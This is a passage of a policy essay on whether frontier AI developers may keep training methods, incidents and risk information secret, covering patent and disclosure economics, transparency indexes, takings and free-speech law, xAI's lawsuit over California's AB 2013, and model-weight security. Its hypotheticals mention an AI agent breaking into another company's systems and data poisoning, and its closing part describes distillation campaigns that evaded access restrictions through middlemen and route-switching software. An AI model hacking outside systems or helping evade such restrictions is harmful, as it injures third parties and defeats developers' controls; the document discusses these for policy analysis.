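Patents work badly for AI training. The application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A rival could then use the method inside its own data center, where the patent holder would struggle to detect it. Patents are also slow. Half of the US patent applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months to issue, according to *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022), and an AI training method could be obsolete by then. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data cannot be patented, although an improvement to the machine learning itself still might be.

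Copyright protects the text of a computer program but not the method behind it, so a rival can write its own program that does the same thing. It is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights at all, because a largely automatic process produces them and US law requires a human author.

Secrecy suits training methods well. Competitors can buy a product and study it, but they rarely see the process that made it. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, therefore expect inventors of processes to find secrecy relatively attractive. A chatbot's customers see its answers but learn little about how the developer trained it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that fierce competition for engineers and the shortage of other legal protection have led AI companies to sue competitors and former employees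 over trade secrets.

Open-weight developers also withhold information about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A company can release a finished model without losing its advantage if it alone knows how to make the next one.

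### Villasenor's case for AI

Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the incentive argument about AI to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He said that trade secrets let American developers profit from their investments, and broad transparency rules would force them to give up what distinguishes them from competitors. He objected most to rules that require developers to disclose detailed information about how an AI system works before there is any sign that it is flawed.

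Villasenor also warned against collecting secrets in one place. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, would have made developers tell the government how they protected the weights of certain large models, as well as the location and computing power of their large clusters. Villasenor thought that state-sponsored hackers would target such a database and would probably get in. Thieves had already taken data on 21.5 million people from US government computers. A list of a company's security measures would then help the hackers break into the company as well.

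Villasenor's position is more moderate than the ordinary-business reading of parity. He accepts that regulators sometimes need to see trade secrets, but asks the government to keep such demands strictly limited and to promise confidentiality. That promise matters because a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, lets agencies refuse public requests for business information they received in confidence. He also says that companies should not use trade secrets to escape liability. If an AI system injures someone, outside experts may need to read its source code, and a court can order them to keep it confidential. He adds that companies should not stop engineers from taking their general skills to a competitor, since many AI companies began that way.

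His testimony offers little support for hiding incidents, since an incident report comes after a flaw has appeared. His view is harder to apply to a company that uses a powerful model in secret for six months while nothing visibly goes wrong, because no known flaw justifies asking for disclosure. Here his conclusion depends partly on how dangerous he thinks AI is. He rejects the idea that AI is an existential threat, and he would limit new rules to harms that existing law does not cover. Someone who fears that the first serious failure could be catastrophic will not want to wait for evidence of a flaw.

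Villasenor also considers what happens if an AI system develops an excellent algorithm that no employee understands, a question that has become more practical as AI does more of the research. He argues that the company can still own the algorithm as a trade secret, because the legal definition requires that outsiders not know the information but does not require that the owner know it. To sue a thief, however, the company would have to describe the algorithm in some detail. The company could not explain the algorithm to a regulator, but it could report that its staff did not understand it, and the regulator might find that more worrying than the algorithm itself.

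### What happened when governments changed the rules

No government has forced AI developers to publish their best methods, so the closest evidence comes from other industries.

European accounting rules provide one test. Limited-liability companies above a certain size must publish full financial statements and a management report on their risks, research and strategy. Smaller private companies may generally publish only a short balance sheet, and the size limits differ between countries. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, compared industries where many companies exceeded these limits with industries where few did, using data from up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. To keep national differences in company size from distorting the comparison, they applied each country's limits to the same Europe-wide distribution of company sizes.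 They measured innovation mainly with a confidential survey, so companies had little reason to hide their projects.

When another 10 percent of an industry's companies had to report, the share of companies that innovated fell by 5 percent, for example from 40 percent to 38 percent. But the industry's total spending on innovation did not fall, because some companies, probably large ones, spent more. The companies that had to report innovated less, while others benefited from what those companies revealed. Companies developed fewer inventions of their own but did not produce fewer imitations, which suggests that the rules discouraged some valuable work.

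Germany provided a second test, because it did not seriously enforce its reporting rules until a reform in 2007. Breuer and colleagues followed more than 20,000 companies from 2002 to 2013 and compared local markets that the reform affected to different degrees. This time total spending fell too. The decline seems to have come mostly from small niche markets with only one or two companies, where a larger competitor could see from published accounts that there was money to make.

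These results support the incentive argument, but they apply only partly to frontier AI. Size-based rules mostly affect small companies, and the largest European companies had to report anyway. Frontier developers are large, and their rivals already know that the market is profitable. The evidence better supports exempting small challengers, as California's SB 53 does by applying its fuller duties only above a revenue threshold.

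Earlier publication of patents had nearly the opposite effect. US patent applications used to stay secret until the government granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Under a law that Congress passed in 1999, applications filed from late November 2000 onward became public after 18 months. Opponents, including 26 Nobel laureates, had warned that this would harm inventors and lead to fewer inventions. Hegde and colleagues tested the prediction on 316,563 US applications that each had a "twin", an application for the same invention in Europe, where applications already became public after 18 months. Because the twins described the same invention, differences between them were unlikely to come from the quality of the idea.

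After the change, later patents cited the American applications 14.7 percent more often over ten years, and the first citations arrived sooner. Very similar patents became less common and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies wasted less money duplicating each other's work. Companies whose patents were disclosed about 16 additional months earlier because of the law raised their research spending by 4 percent. But while companies innovated more when their rivals had to reveal more, they innovated less when their own inventions became visible to competitors.

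Publication also made ideas easier to sell. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that after the law changed, biomedical companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner. Arrow's buyer could now read about an invention before negotiating, while the seller's patent application gave some protection against copying.

An inventor whose application was published after 18 months still expected a patent, and the 1999 law let inventors claim royalties for use of the invention between publication and grant. Inventors who gave up foreign protection could also opt out of early publication. An AI developer forced to publish a training method would get nothing in return. So the patent evidence supports publishing methods in exchange for exclusive rights, but it doesn't show that forced publication without those rights would be harmless.

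From the 1980s, most US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened protection of trade secrets to different degrees in different states. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that between 1979 and 1998 the act was associated with 3.1 percent more research spending at the average company in computers and office equipment and 3.2 percent more in pharmaceuticals, but no significant change in industrial machinery or in soaps and cleaners. This is the clearest support for the claim that secrecy encourages research, although the effect is small. The study measures the effect of strengthening existing protection, so removing all protection could reduce research by much more.

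The same laws seem to have reduced publication. Manufacturers took out 38.6 percent fewer patents where the act applied, according to *Secrecy and Patents*. Ganglmair and Reimers found that the drop was especially large for processes, and their simulations suggest that this drop could substantially reduce later innovation that builds on earlier work. These findings are evidence against the hope that stronger protection makes companies more open. Lemley could still be right, because a company can patent less and still tell its partners more in private, which patent records would not show.

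Some states also let employers stop inventors from joining a competitor where they would "inevitably disclose" trade secrets. *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, by Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, compared inventors in these states with inventors elsewhere and concluded that this stronger secrecy hurt innovation. The paper measured innovation by patents, so part of the decline could be a switch from patents to secrecy. But California courts reject the doctrine and generally refuse to enforce agreements not to compete. Most leading American AI developers grew up there and still attracted investors, even though employees can carry much of what they know to a rival.

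### How much AI developers disclose

If developers withheld only what rivals could use, there would be little more to ask them to disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, helps to check whether that is all they withhold. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish, such as the sources of their training data, the results of safety tests and their whistleblower policies.

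The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* cautions that the researchers had changed the criteria and made several stricter, so part of the fall may not reflect new secrecy. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but a year later it did not. Meta's score fell by nearly half, to 31.

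IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures that affect the whole industry. But IBM's score does not prove that OpenAI could publish as much without putting itself at a disadvantage. IBM sells mostly to businesses, which may demand such information, and its models do not compete at the frontier, so it probably has fewer secrets that a leading developer would want. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

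The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. The first two come close to being part of the recipe for a model, so the incentive argument would predict secrecy about them. The others are harder to explain this way, although customer lists and usage figures can have commercial value. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its models. A model that has already seen the test questions gets a misleadingly high score, so buyers have good reason to ask about the overlap, and the answer would not tell a rival how to build the model.

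The previous edition is a better test of whether silence protects valuable secrets. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. Some of it was harmless, such as a statement that the company did not use human labor to create training data. Companies had apparently kept much of this information private because nobody had given them a reason to write it down.

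*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the more general claim that AI developers could disclose more without an immediate loss of innovation or security. In economic terms, the report holds that they have not reached the Pareto frontier, where getting more of one good means giving up some of another. Developers could publish what their competitors already know and give sensitive information to the government in confidence. Much of this would require little extra work because the companies already collect the information for their own use.

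This is plausible for a young industry, and the 2024 reports support it. But the California report presents the claim as a strong belief and does not measure the harm from particular disclosures. A developer may not know what its competitors know, and a regulator is even less likely to. Publishing can also harm a company without helping its rivals, since each detailed statement gives plaintiffs and journalists something to check. And the claim applies only to the easy disclosures, so companies face the trade-off again once they have made them.

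### Recipes and results

In the example of the cheaper training method, the whole $600 million saving comes from knowing how to train a model for less. The developer could announce that its newest model is dangerously good at hacking, or that one of its agents had broken into another company, and still keep the saving. The incentive argument justifies keeping a fact secret only to the extent that rivals could profit from it. It therefore applies to most training methods, much less to risk assessments, and hardly at all to most incidents.

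Even when a report contains something an outsider could exploit, total secrecy is rarely the best response. Computer security researchers faced this problem decades earlier with software flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the practice many of them adopted, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes it after a delay that gives the company time to respond. An AI developer could report an incident the same way, giving the technical details first to the people who can fix the problem.

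Defenders of secrecy reasonably reply that results can be valuable to rivals too, because a company that learns what is possible knows where to invest. The European evidence supports this. The companies that Breuer and colleagues studied had to publish financial information, not their inventions, and even that discouraged some of them from innovating.

Suppose a rival sees four possible ways to cut its own training costs by $600 million. Each would cost $200 million to try, at most one works, and the rival thinks there is an even chance that none does. Trying them one after another would cost $650 million on average for an expected saving of $300 million, so it doesn't start. Then another developer announces that it has cut its costs by 30 percent, without saying how. If the rival infers that one of the four approaches works, it can expect to spend $500 million to save $600 million, so the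 search becomes worthwhile. The announcement is then worth $100 million to the rival, and learning which approach works would be worth another $300 million.

Something similar may have happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its training method. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have had help beyond the announcement. But every developer now knew that this kind of training worked, and most of them soon had reasoning models of their own.

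OpenAI revealed that result voluntarily, to attract users. Companies do this whenever they sell a product, so a disclosure rule adds a burden mainly when it covers results they would otherwise keep secret, such as what an unreleased model can do. The burden also depends on when they must disclose. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a result from the previous year will often be out of date.

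Rivals can occasionally learn something from an incident too. If an agent breaks into a well-defended company, for example, a competitor might learn that it is good at hacking. That is a reason to leave some details out of a public report, but it doesn't justify keeping the incident from a regulator.

The argument also leaves out harm to outsiders. Arrow showed that companies do too little research when the benefits go to other people, and by the same logic they do too much when the harms do. Suppose the cheaper training method also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs outsiders $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, which is more than the method saves, but a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the accident still counts on its $400 million and goes ahead. Protecting its incentive would then make society worse off. Outsiders cannot tell whether a project is like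 this without the developer's information about its risks.

The company that used its best model in secret from January to July had reason to hide that its rate of progress had tripled, because rivals who found out might move more of their computing power into automating their own research. If it had to publish the figure in January, it could lose part of its lead. But it would probably have built the model anyway, since tripling its rate of progress is very valuable even when competitors know it is possible. Telling a regulator in confidence would hurt the company much less, if the regulator could keep the secret.

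## Trade secrets as property and forced disclosure as speech

The incentive argument defends secrecy by its consequences, so it cannot justify keeping a secret whose disclosure would do more good than harm. Some defenders of secrecy argue from rights instead. They hold that a company owns what it discovers and may stay silent about it, and that a government wrongs the company by forcing it to publish, even if everyone else benefits.

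### Owning a discovery

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a strong version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a medical researcher who makes an effective new drug from easily available materials and refuses to sell it except on his terms. Patients who can't meet those terms are no worse off than if he had never made the drug, so in Nozick's view he hasn't wronged them. A developer could make the same argument about a secret training method, since its competitors can still do everything they could do before the method was invented.

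Nozick added the condition that acquiring property must not leave others worse off than they would otherwise have been. A secret training method probably meets this condition. An unreleased model that might break into other companies' computers may not, because those companies would be safer if the developer had never built it. The drug example therefore supports keeping the training method secret, but not concealing the danger the model poses.

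The philosopher Sissela Bok examined corporate secrecy in *Secrets* (1982). She argues that lying is wrong unless something justifies it, but that secrecy can be harmless or even necessary. People need some control over what others know about them in order to protect their identity, plans, actions and property. Bok grants companies part of this protection. A company has good reason to hide unfinished projects from competitors, and may not start a project it can't hide. But she wants a stronger justification for secrecy from more powerful organizations, because they can do more harm when nobody can check them.

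Bok did not think that property could supply this justification by itself. A second person can use an idea without taking it away from the first, which isn't true of land or machines. Companies also build on other people's knowledge, so it is hard to say how much of a discovery is theirs. And even undisputed ownership doesn't settle what an owner may hide. A man who owns a well can keep strangers off his land, but if he sells the water, he can't hide from buyers that it contains arsenic.

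She was also skeptical of appeals to privacy, which she defined as protection from unwanted access by other people. Privacy matters because individuals have bodies, relationships and thoughts they need to shield from others. A large company has none of these, and although its employees do, it can report an accident without disclosing their medical records.

Bok's objections still leave companies with a claim. Shareholders are people, and they paid for the research. If the government publishes the results, shareholders lose something of value, and it seems unfair to make them bear the whole cost of a benefit to the public. That complaint carries weight in American constitutional law, but owning a trade secret doesn't give a company the right to refuse disclosure.

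### Pesticides and cigarettes

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. The agency could then use the data to evaluate competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public.

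Whether the agency had taken anything depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before or after those years, because it knew there was no such guarantee and submitted the data anyway in order to sell pesticides.

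A footnote in the opinion matters even more for AI. The Court explained that if published data shows a pesticide has harmful side effects and sales fall, the manufacturer loses money because customers know more about the product, not because it has lost a trade secret. The manufacturer's advantage over competitors in making pesticides is unchanged. By that reasoning, a developer whose customers leave after reading about a dangerous incident has no claim for compensation.

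Most regulation reduces the value of somebody's property, and the government rarely has to compensate the owner. Courts usually decide when it must by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost its bid to build an office tower on top of it. The factors are how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and the character of the government's action. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that the meaning of the third factor is often mysterious. A rule that eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property can count as a taking without this balancing.

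Tobacco companies won the clearest victory for secrecy. Massachusetts required them to report the additives in each brand of cigarettes, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the requirement. According to Musser, it is the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret is automatically a taking because it destroys the secret completely. The other would apply that rule only to land, but thought that the law failed the *Penn Central* test because a possible benefit to health did not justify destroying valuable recipes.

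The companies in these cases made products that can kill people. They had to give the government information about those products, and the litigation was mostly about how the government could then use it. If AI developers have the same property rights as pesticide makers, they can demand that a regulator keep its promises, but they can't refuse to give it information.

### When the government can make a company speak

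The First Amendment protects choosing not to speak as well as speaking. Otherwise a government could make its critics recite its opinions. But governments also make companies list the ingredients in food and the side effects of medicine, and few people think this violates freedom of speech.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that required an Ohio lawyer to mention court costs in his advertising. He had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe those costs. The Court reasoned that people value commercial speech mainly for the information it gives customers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in leaving out a relevant fact.

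*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply to a disclosure law, and the court's choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | What it usually covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
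| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and usually survive *Zauderer*. But courts have become less willing to call a disclosure uncontroversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule requiring warnings about mobile phone radiation. Courts later struck down required cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

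California eventually lost an important case over a 2022 social media law. The law required large platforms to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and on what they did about posts in those categories. The owner of X, formerly Twitter, sued. California argued that the law only required transparency about existing policies, and the trial judge agreed and applied *Zauderer*.

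The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The judges thought that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about what counts as racism or misinformation were not. They also rejected the argument that speech is commercial whenever it might influence a customer. They pointed out that some users might choose a platform based on its managers' political affiliations, but that a state could not treat a law requiring the company to reveal those affiliations as ordinary commercial regulation. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reporting requirement could survive it.

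AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) welcomed the ruling as a defeat for attempts to shame platforms into removing lawful posts. Such attempts are a good reason to distrust some transparency laws. A government that can't ban speech may require reports about it, knowing that the reports will cause trouble for companies that allow it. But this worry applies less to a law that requires a company to report that its software broke into somebody's computer, since the government can punish such break-ins directly.

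A year later, the same court upheld a different disclosure law, Oregon's requirement that drug makers report information about certain prescription drugs. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) explains that the state generally posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless publishing them is in the public interest. The manufacturers' association, PhRMA, argued that the law compelled speech and that any publication of a secret under this exception would be a taking. According to FindLaw, the court rejected both claims. It found that helping buyers negotiate drug prices was a substantial interest under *Central Hudson*, and it applied the *Penn Central* factors to the takings claim. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the panel's reasoning would leave drug makers unable to bring takings claims at all.

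### xAI's lawsuit against California

AB 2013, California's law on training data, brought these questions to AI. Since January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California has had to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and does not exempt small companies. The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists. They include who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, when the developer collected them and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law exempts certain security, aviation and military systems but has no exception for trade secrets.

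xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, sued on December 29, 2025. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out three claims.

xAI first argued that the law takes its property. It said a model is only as good as its data, so a rival who learned where the data came from would immediately get the same data. The whole value of a trade secret is the right to exclude others, and publication ends that right. xAI also argued that the law failed each part of the *Penn Central* test. The company said it began investing in early 2023, when it had no reason to expect such a law, and legislators introduced the bill only in January 2024. It said disclosure would wipe out its advantage and mainly benefit its competitors.

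xAI's second claim was that the law compels speech and should face strict scrutiny. It pointed to a legislative analysis that described the law as a way to identify and reduce bias, and argued that California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing what they learn from. It added that customers care how well a model performs, which they can learn from its test results, and have little use for a list of datasets. The third claim was that the law is too vague, since a developer can't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

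Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found xAI was entitled to sue because the state had not promised to refrain from enforcing the law against it. But he found the property claim too abstract, since xAI had not shown that the summaries would reveal any trade secret.

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. A customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Bernal found nothing in the law that dictated what developers' models should say. He noted that the remark about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a labor group that supported the bill. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, observing that xAI used the word "dataset"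 throughout its own complaint.

Still, Bernal declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising, though he said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. Under the stricter *Central Hudson* test, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Evidence might show that the summaries hardly help consumers or that California had demanded more than it needed. Consumer curiosity alone is also generally not a substantial state interest.

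xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a brief that called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered that it was asking for ordinary facts about a product and that xAI still had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

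Several groups filed briefs for the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compared the summaries to ingredient labels and noted that xAI's own lawyers had compared training data to ingredients when discussing trade secrets. The comparison helps both sides, because food companies have to list their ingredients but can usually keep their recipes secret, and xAI thinks its list of ingredients is a large part of its recipe. The brief also answered the objection that no company would volunteer this information. Tobacco companies have no commercial reason to mention cancer either, so governments require them to warn about it.

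MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarizes another brief, in which AI researchers argued that undisclosed training data can contain personal information, illegal material and questions from the tests developers use to measure their models. Training on test questions inflates a model's scores, which weakens xAI's advice to judge a model by its test results.

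The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28. The law remains in force in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the case in his court. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so xAI could lose the appeal and still win the lawsuit.

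Forrest's question is probably the best one defenders of secrecy can ask. If a state can demand any fact that might interest a customer, it can demand almost anything, including the political affiliations in the *X Corp.* example. A good answer has to identify a purpose other than satisfying curiosity, and preventing injuries to third parties is a much better one than helping people compare chatbots.

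### What a company actually loses

xAI's property claim depends on how much detail California wants. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company that has invented a better rule for filtering its data. It can disclose that it filters the data without revealing the rule. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners and information from users, which tells a rival very little. xAI posted a summary of its own as a precaution, and told the court that it "does not reveal its trade secrets". So some level of disclosure costs the company no property at all, and the dispute is over whether California will insist on more.

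The weakness of this defense of the law is that a summary too vague to help a rival may also be too vague to help anyone else. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model, Grok, trained on her drawings won't find out from a statement that it used public internet data. Under *Central Hudson*, the less a disclosure helps the public, the harder it is to justify requiring it. California therefore has to show that the summaries it requires are detailed enough to be useful without revealing anything that gives xAI an advantage. This seems possible for some topics, such as the dates of the data or whether it includes personal information, but harder for a list of sources.

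Confidential disclosure mostly avoids the property problem, because competitors don't learn the secret if the agency keeps it confidential. Under *Monsanto*, an agency that has promised confidentiality may also have to pay if it uses the secret to approve competitors' products. A leak could still destroy the secret, but that risk is a reason for good security and a small staff rather than for treating every confidential report as a seizure of property.

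The speech claim is also weaker when only the government receives the information. In its appeal, xAI tried to distinguish Oregon's drug law because it required reports to a government agency, while AB 2013 requires publication. If that distinction matters, a confidential report about a dangerous model should be easier to defend than a public summary of training data. But confidentiality isn't always enough. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses write reports about the risk of exposing children to harmful content, even though the law kept those reports confidential. The judges objected that the rule made companies form and record opinions about which lawful speech was harmful.

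Another answer to the property claim is compensation, since the Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system in which an arbitrator would first decide what the data was worth. Musser suggests including a similar system in AI laws, partly because the court in *Philip Morris* struck down a statute that gave the companies no way to claim payment.

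The training method in the earlier example saves a developer $600 million over two runs. If a state published it before the first run and competition passed the whole saving on to customers, the state would owe the developer about $600 million. If rivals would have copied the method after one run anyway, the state would owe about $300 million. No legislature is likely to pay that much to publish a training method, so a right to compensation protects methods quite well in practice. The state would owe little or nothing for publishing a report that the developer's agent had attacked another company, because it wouldn't have to compensate the developer for losing customers who now know about the danger.

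A defender of the moral argument could reply that payment doesn't excuse the wrong, since a family whose home is taken against their will may feel wronged however much the government pays. But a home can have value to its owner that money doesn't replace. A trade secret exists, by legal definition, only where secrecy has economic value, so full payment gives the company nearly everything the secret did. The remaining objection is to being forced at all, and it would apply equally to taxes and food labels.

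### More detailed demands

Musser expects the main conflict to come later, when legislators who find high-level summaries uninformative ask for more detail. Those summaries rarely threaten a trade secret, but AI companies will have better cases against more detailed requirements. Detailed information about data collection could even help someone commit data poisoning, which means planting corrupted material where a developer will gather it. Hattingh points out that outsiders need some of the same information to judge whether a model is vulnerable to poisoning.

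A state could try to avoid these claims by following *Monsanto* and making disclosure a condition of selling a model, without promising to keep the information secret, so that companies know the terms before they invest. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether this would work, since courts sometimes forbid the government to require people to give up a right in exchange for permission to do something. The approach would work least well for models already on the market. AB 2013 has this weakness because it reaches back to 2022, and a company can't undo its decision to enter the market four years ago. Hattingh replies that California already required disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, so an AI company should have expected something similar. States could also argue that they need not pay compensation when they act in an emergency or to protect public health,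 although courts have not decided whether either exception covers AI.

Disclosures about safety raise a different problem, because the most useful ones are often judgments. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to a product that people can buy or use. The date of an incident is a fact, but an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon is an opinion on a question that experts dispute, and a developer could compare it to the platforms' opinions about hate speech. SB 53 doesn't tell developers what to conclude in their published risk summaries, and it lets them redact trade secrets, so it should be easier to defend than the social media law. Even so, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on speech could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling on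 property or vagueness would probably do less damage to other AI laws.

If courts applied strict scrutiny to safety disclosures, California would have a better argument than it had about social media, because preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a government interest can be. It would still have to show that a less intrusive law would not work. Companies could reply, correctly for some information, that a confidential report to a regulator would protect the public just as well.

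Suppose a company used its best model in secret from January to July, and a state required it to announce in January that its rate of progress had tripled. That figure is factual and reveals no method. But the model was not for sale, so the announcement would not help anyone decide whether to buy it, and a court might refuse to treat the announcement as commercial speech. The company could have a stronger free-speech claim against forced disclosure about its secret model than about a model it sells, even though the secret model might be more dangerous. A confidential report to a regulator would leave the company's trade secrets intact, and the state could defend requiring one as the kind of factual reporting that drug makers and banks already do.

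## Whether disclosure would help foreign rivals

The arguments from incentives and rights are that disclosure harms the company. Defenders of secrecy also argue that it can harm the whole country, because Chinese engineers and intelligence officers can read any report that Californians can.

The argument starts from the military value of advanced AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help attack or defend a network, and one that speeds up research could speed up weapons research too. AI Frontiers notes that both China and Russia have called AI critical to their competitiveness. Villasenor (2025), in *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership*, adds that American companies attract thieves because they are ahead, and warns that overly broad reporting rules would enable economic espionage. On this view, a disclosure law gives rivals information they would otherwise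 have to steal or work out for themselves.

These premises are plausible, but how much a disclosure law would help a rival depends on how the rival catches up. It can steal a model's weights, buy access to the model and distill it, or learn from what the developer publishes. Neither theft nor distillation requires a published report.

### Stealing the weights

In 2024 the research institute RAND described five security levels for protecting AI developers' model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

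| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a modest or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

AI Frontiers compares SL5 to the protection of nuclear weapons. Google said in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model was aligned with SL2, a level not expected to stop a determined foreign government. Outsiders can't tell exactly which level the other developers meet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement in December that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not give a level. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to any government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models.

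Publishing only a company's security level would reveal less than publishing a list of its defenses, although a foreign agency that saw "SL2" would learn that an attack was worth trying. Announcing an unreleased model carries a different risk, because thieves learn what to look for. Suppose the company that kept its best model secret from January to July had announced in January that the model had tripled its rate of progress. Foreign intelligence agencies would have known that the company held a file worth stealing six months before anyone could buy access. This is a good reason to delay a public announcement.

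But secrecy toward the company's own government can make theft more likely. Security is expensive and slows research, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose better security costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion. The upgrade would prevent $1.76 billion in expected losses a year, but only $160 million of that would be the company's, so it doesn't buy the upgrade. A government that knew how weak the security was could require the upgrade or help pay for it.

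### Distilling a model that is on sale

Distillation needs only a model's answers, which developers sell. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

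The companies allegedly used a gray market of middlemen called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and used software that switched routes when a developer blocked one. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

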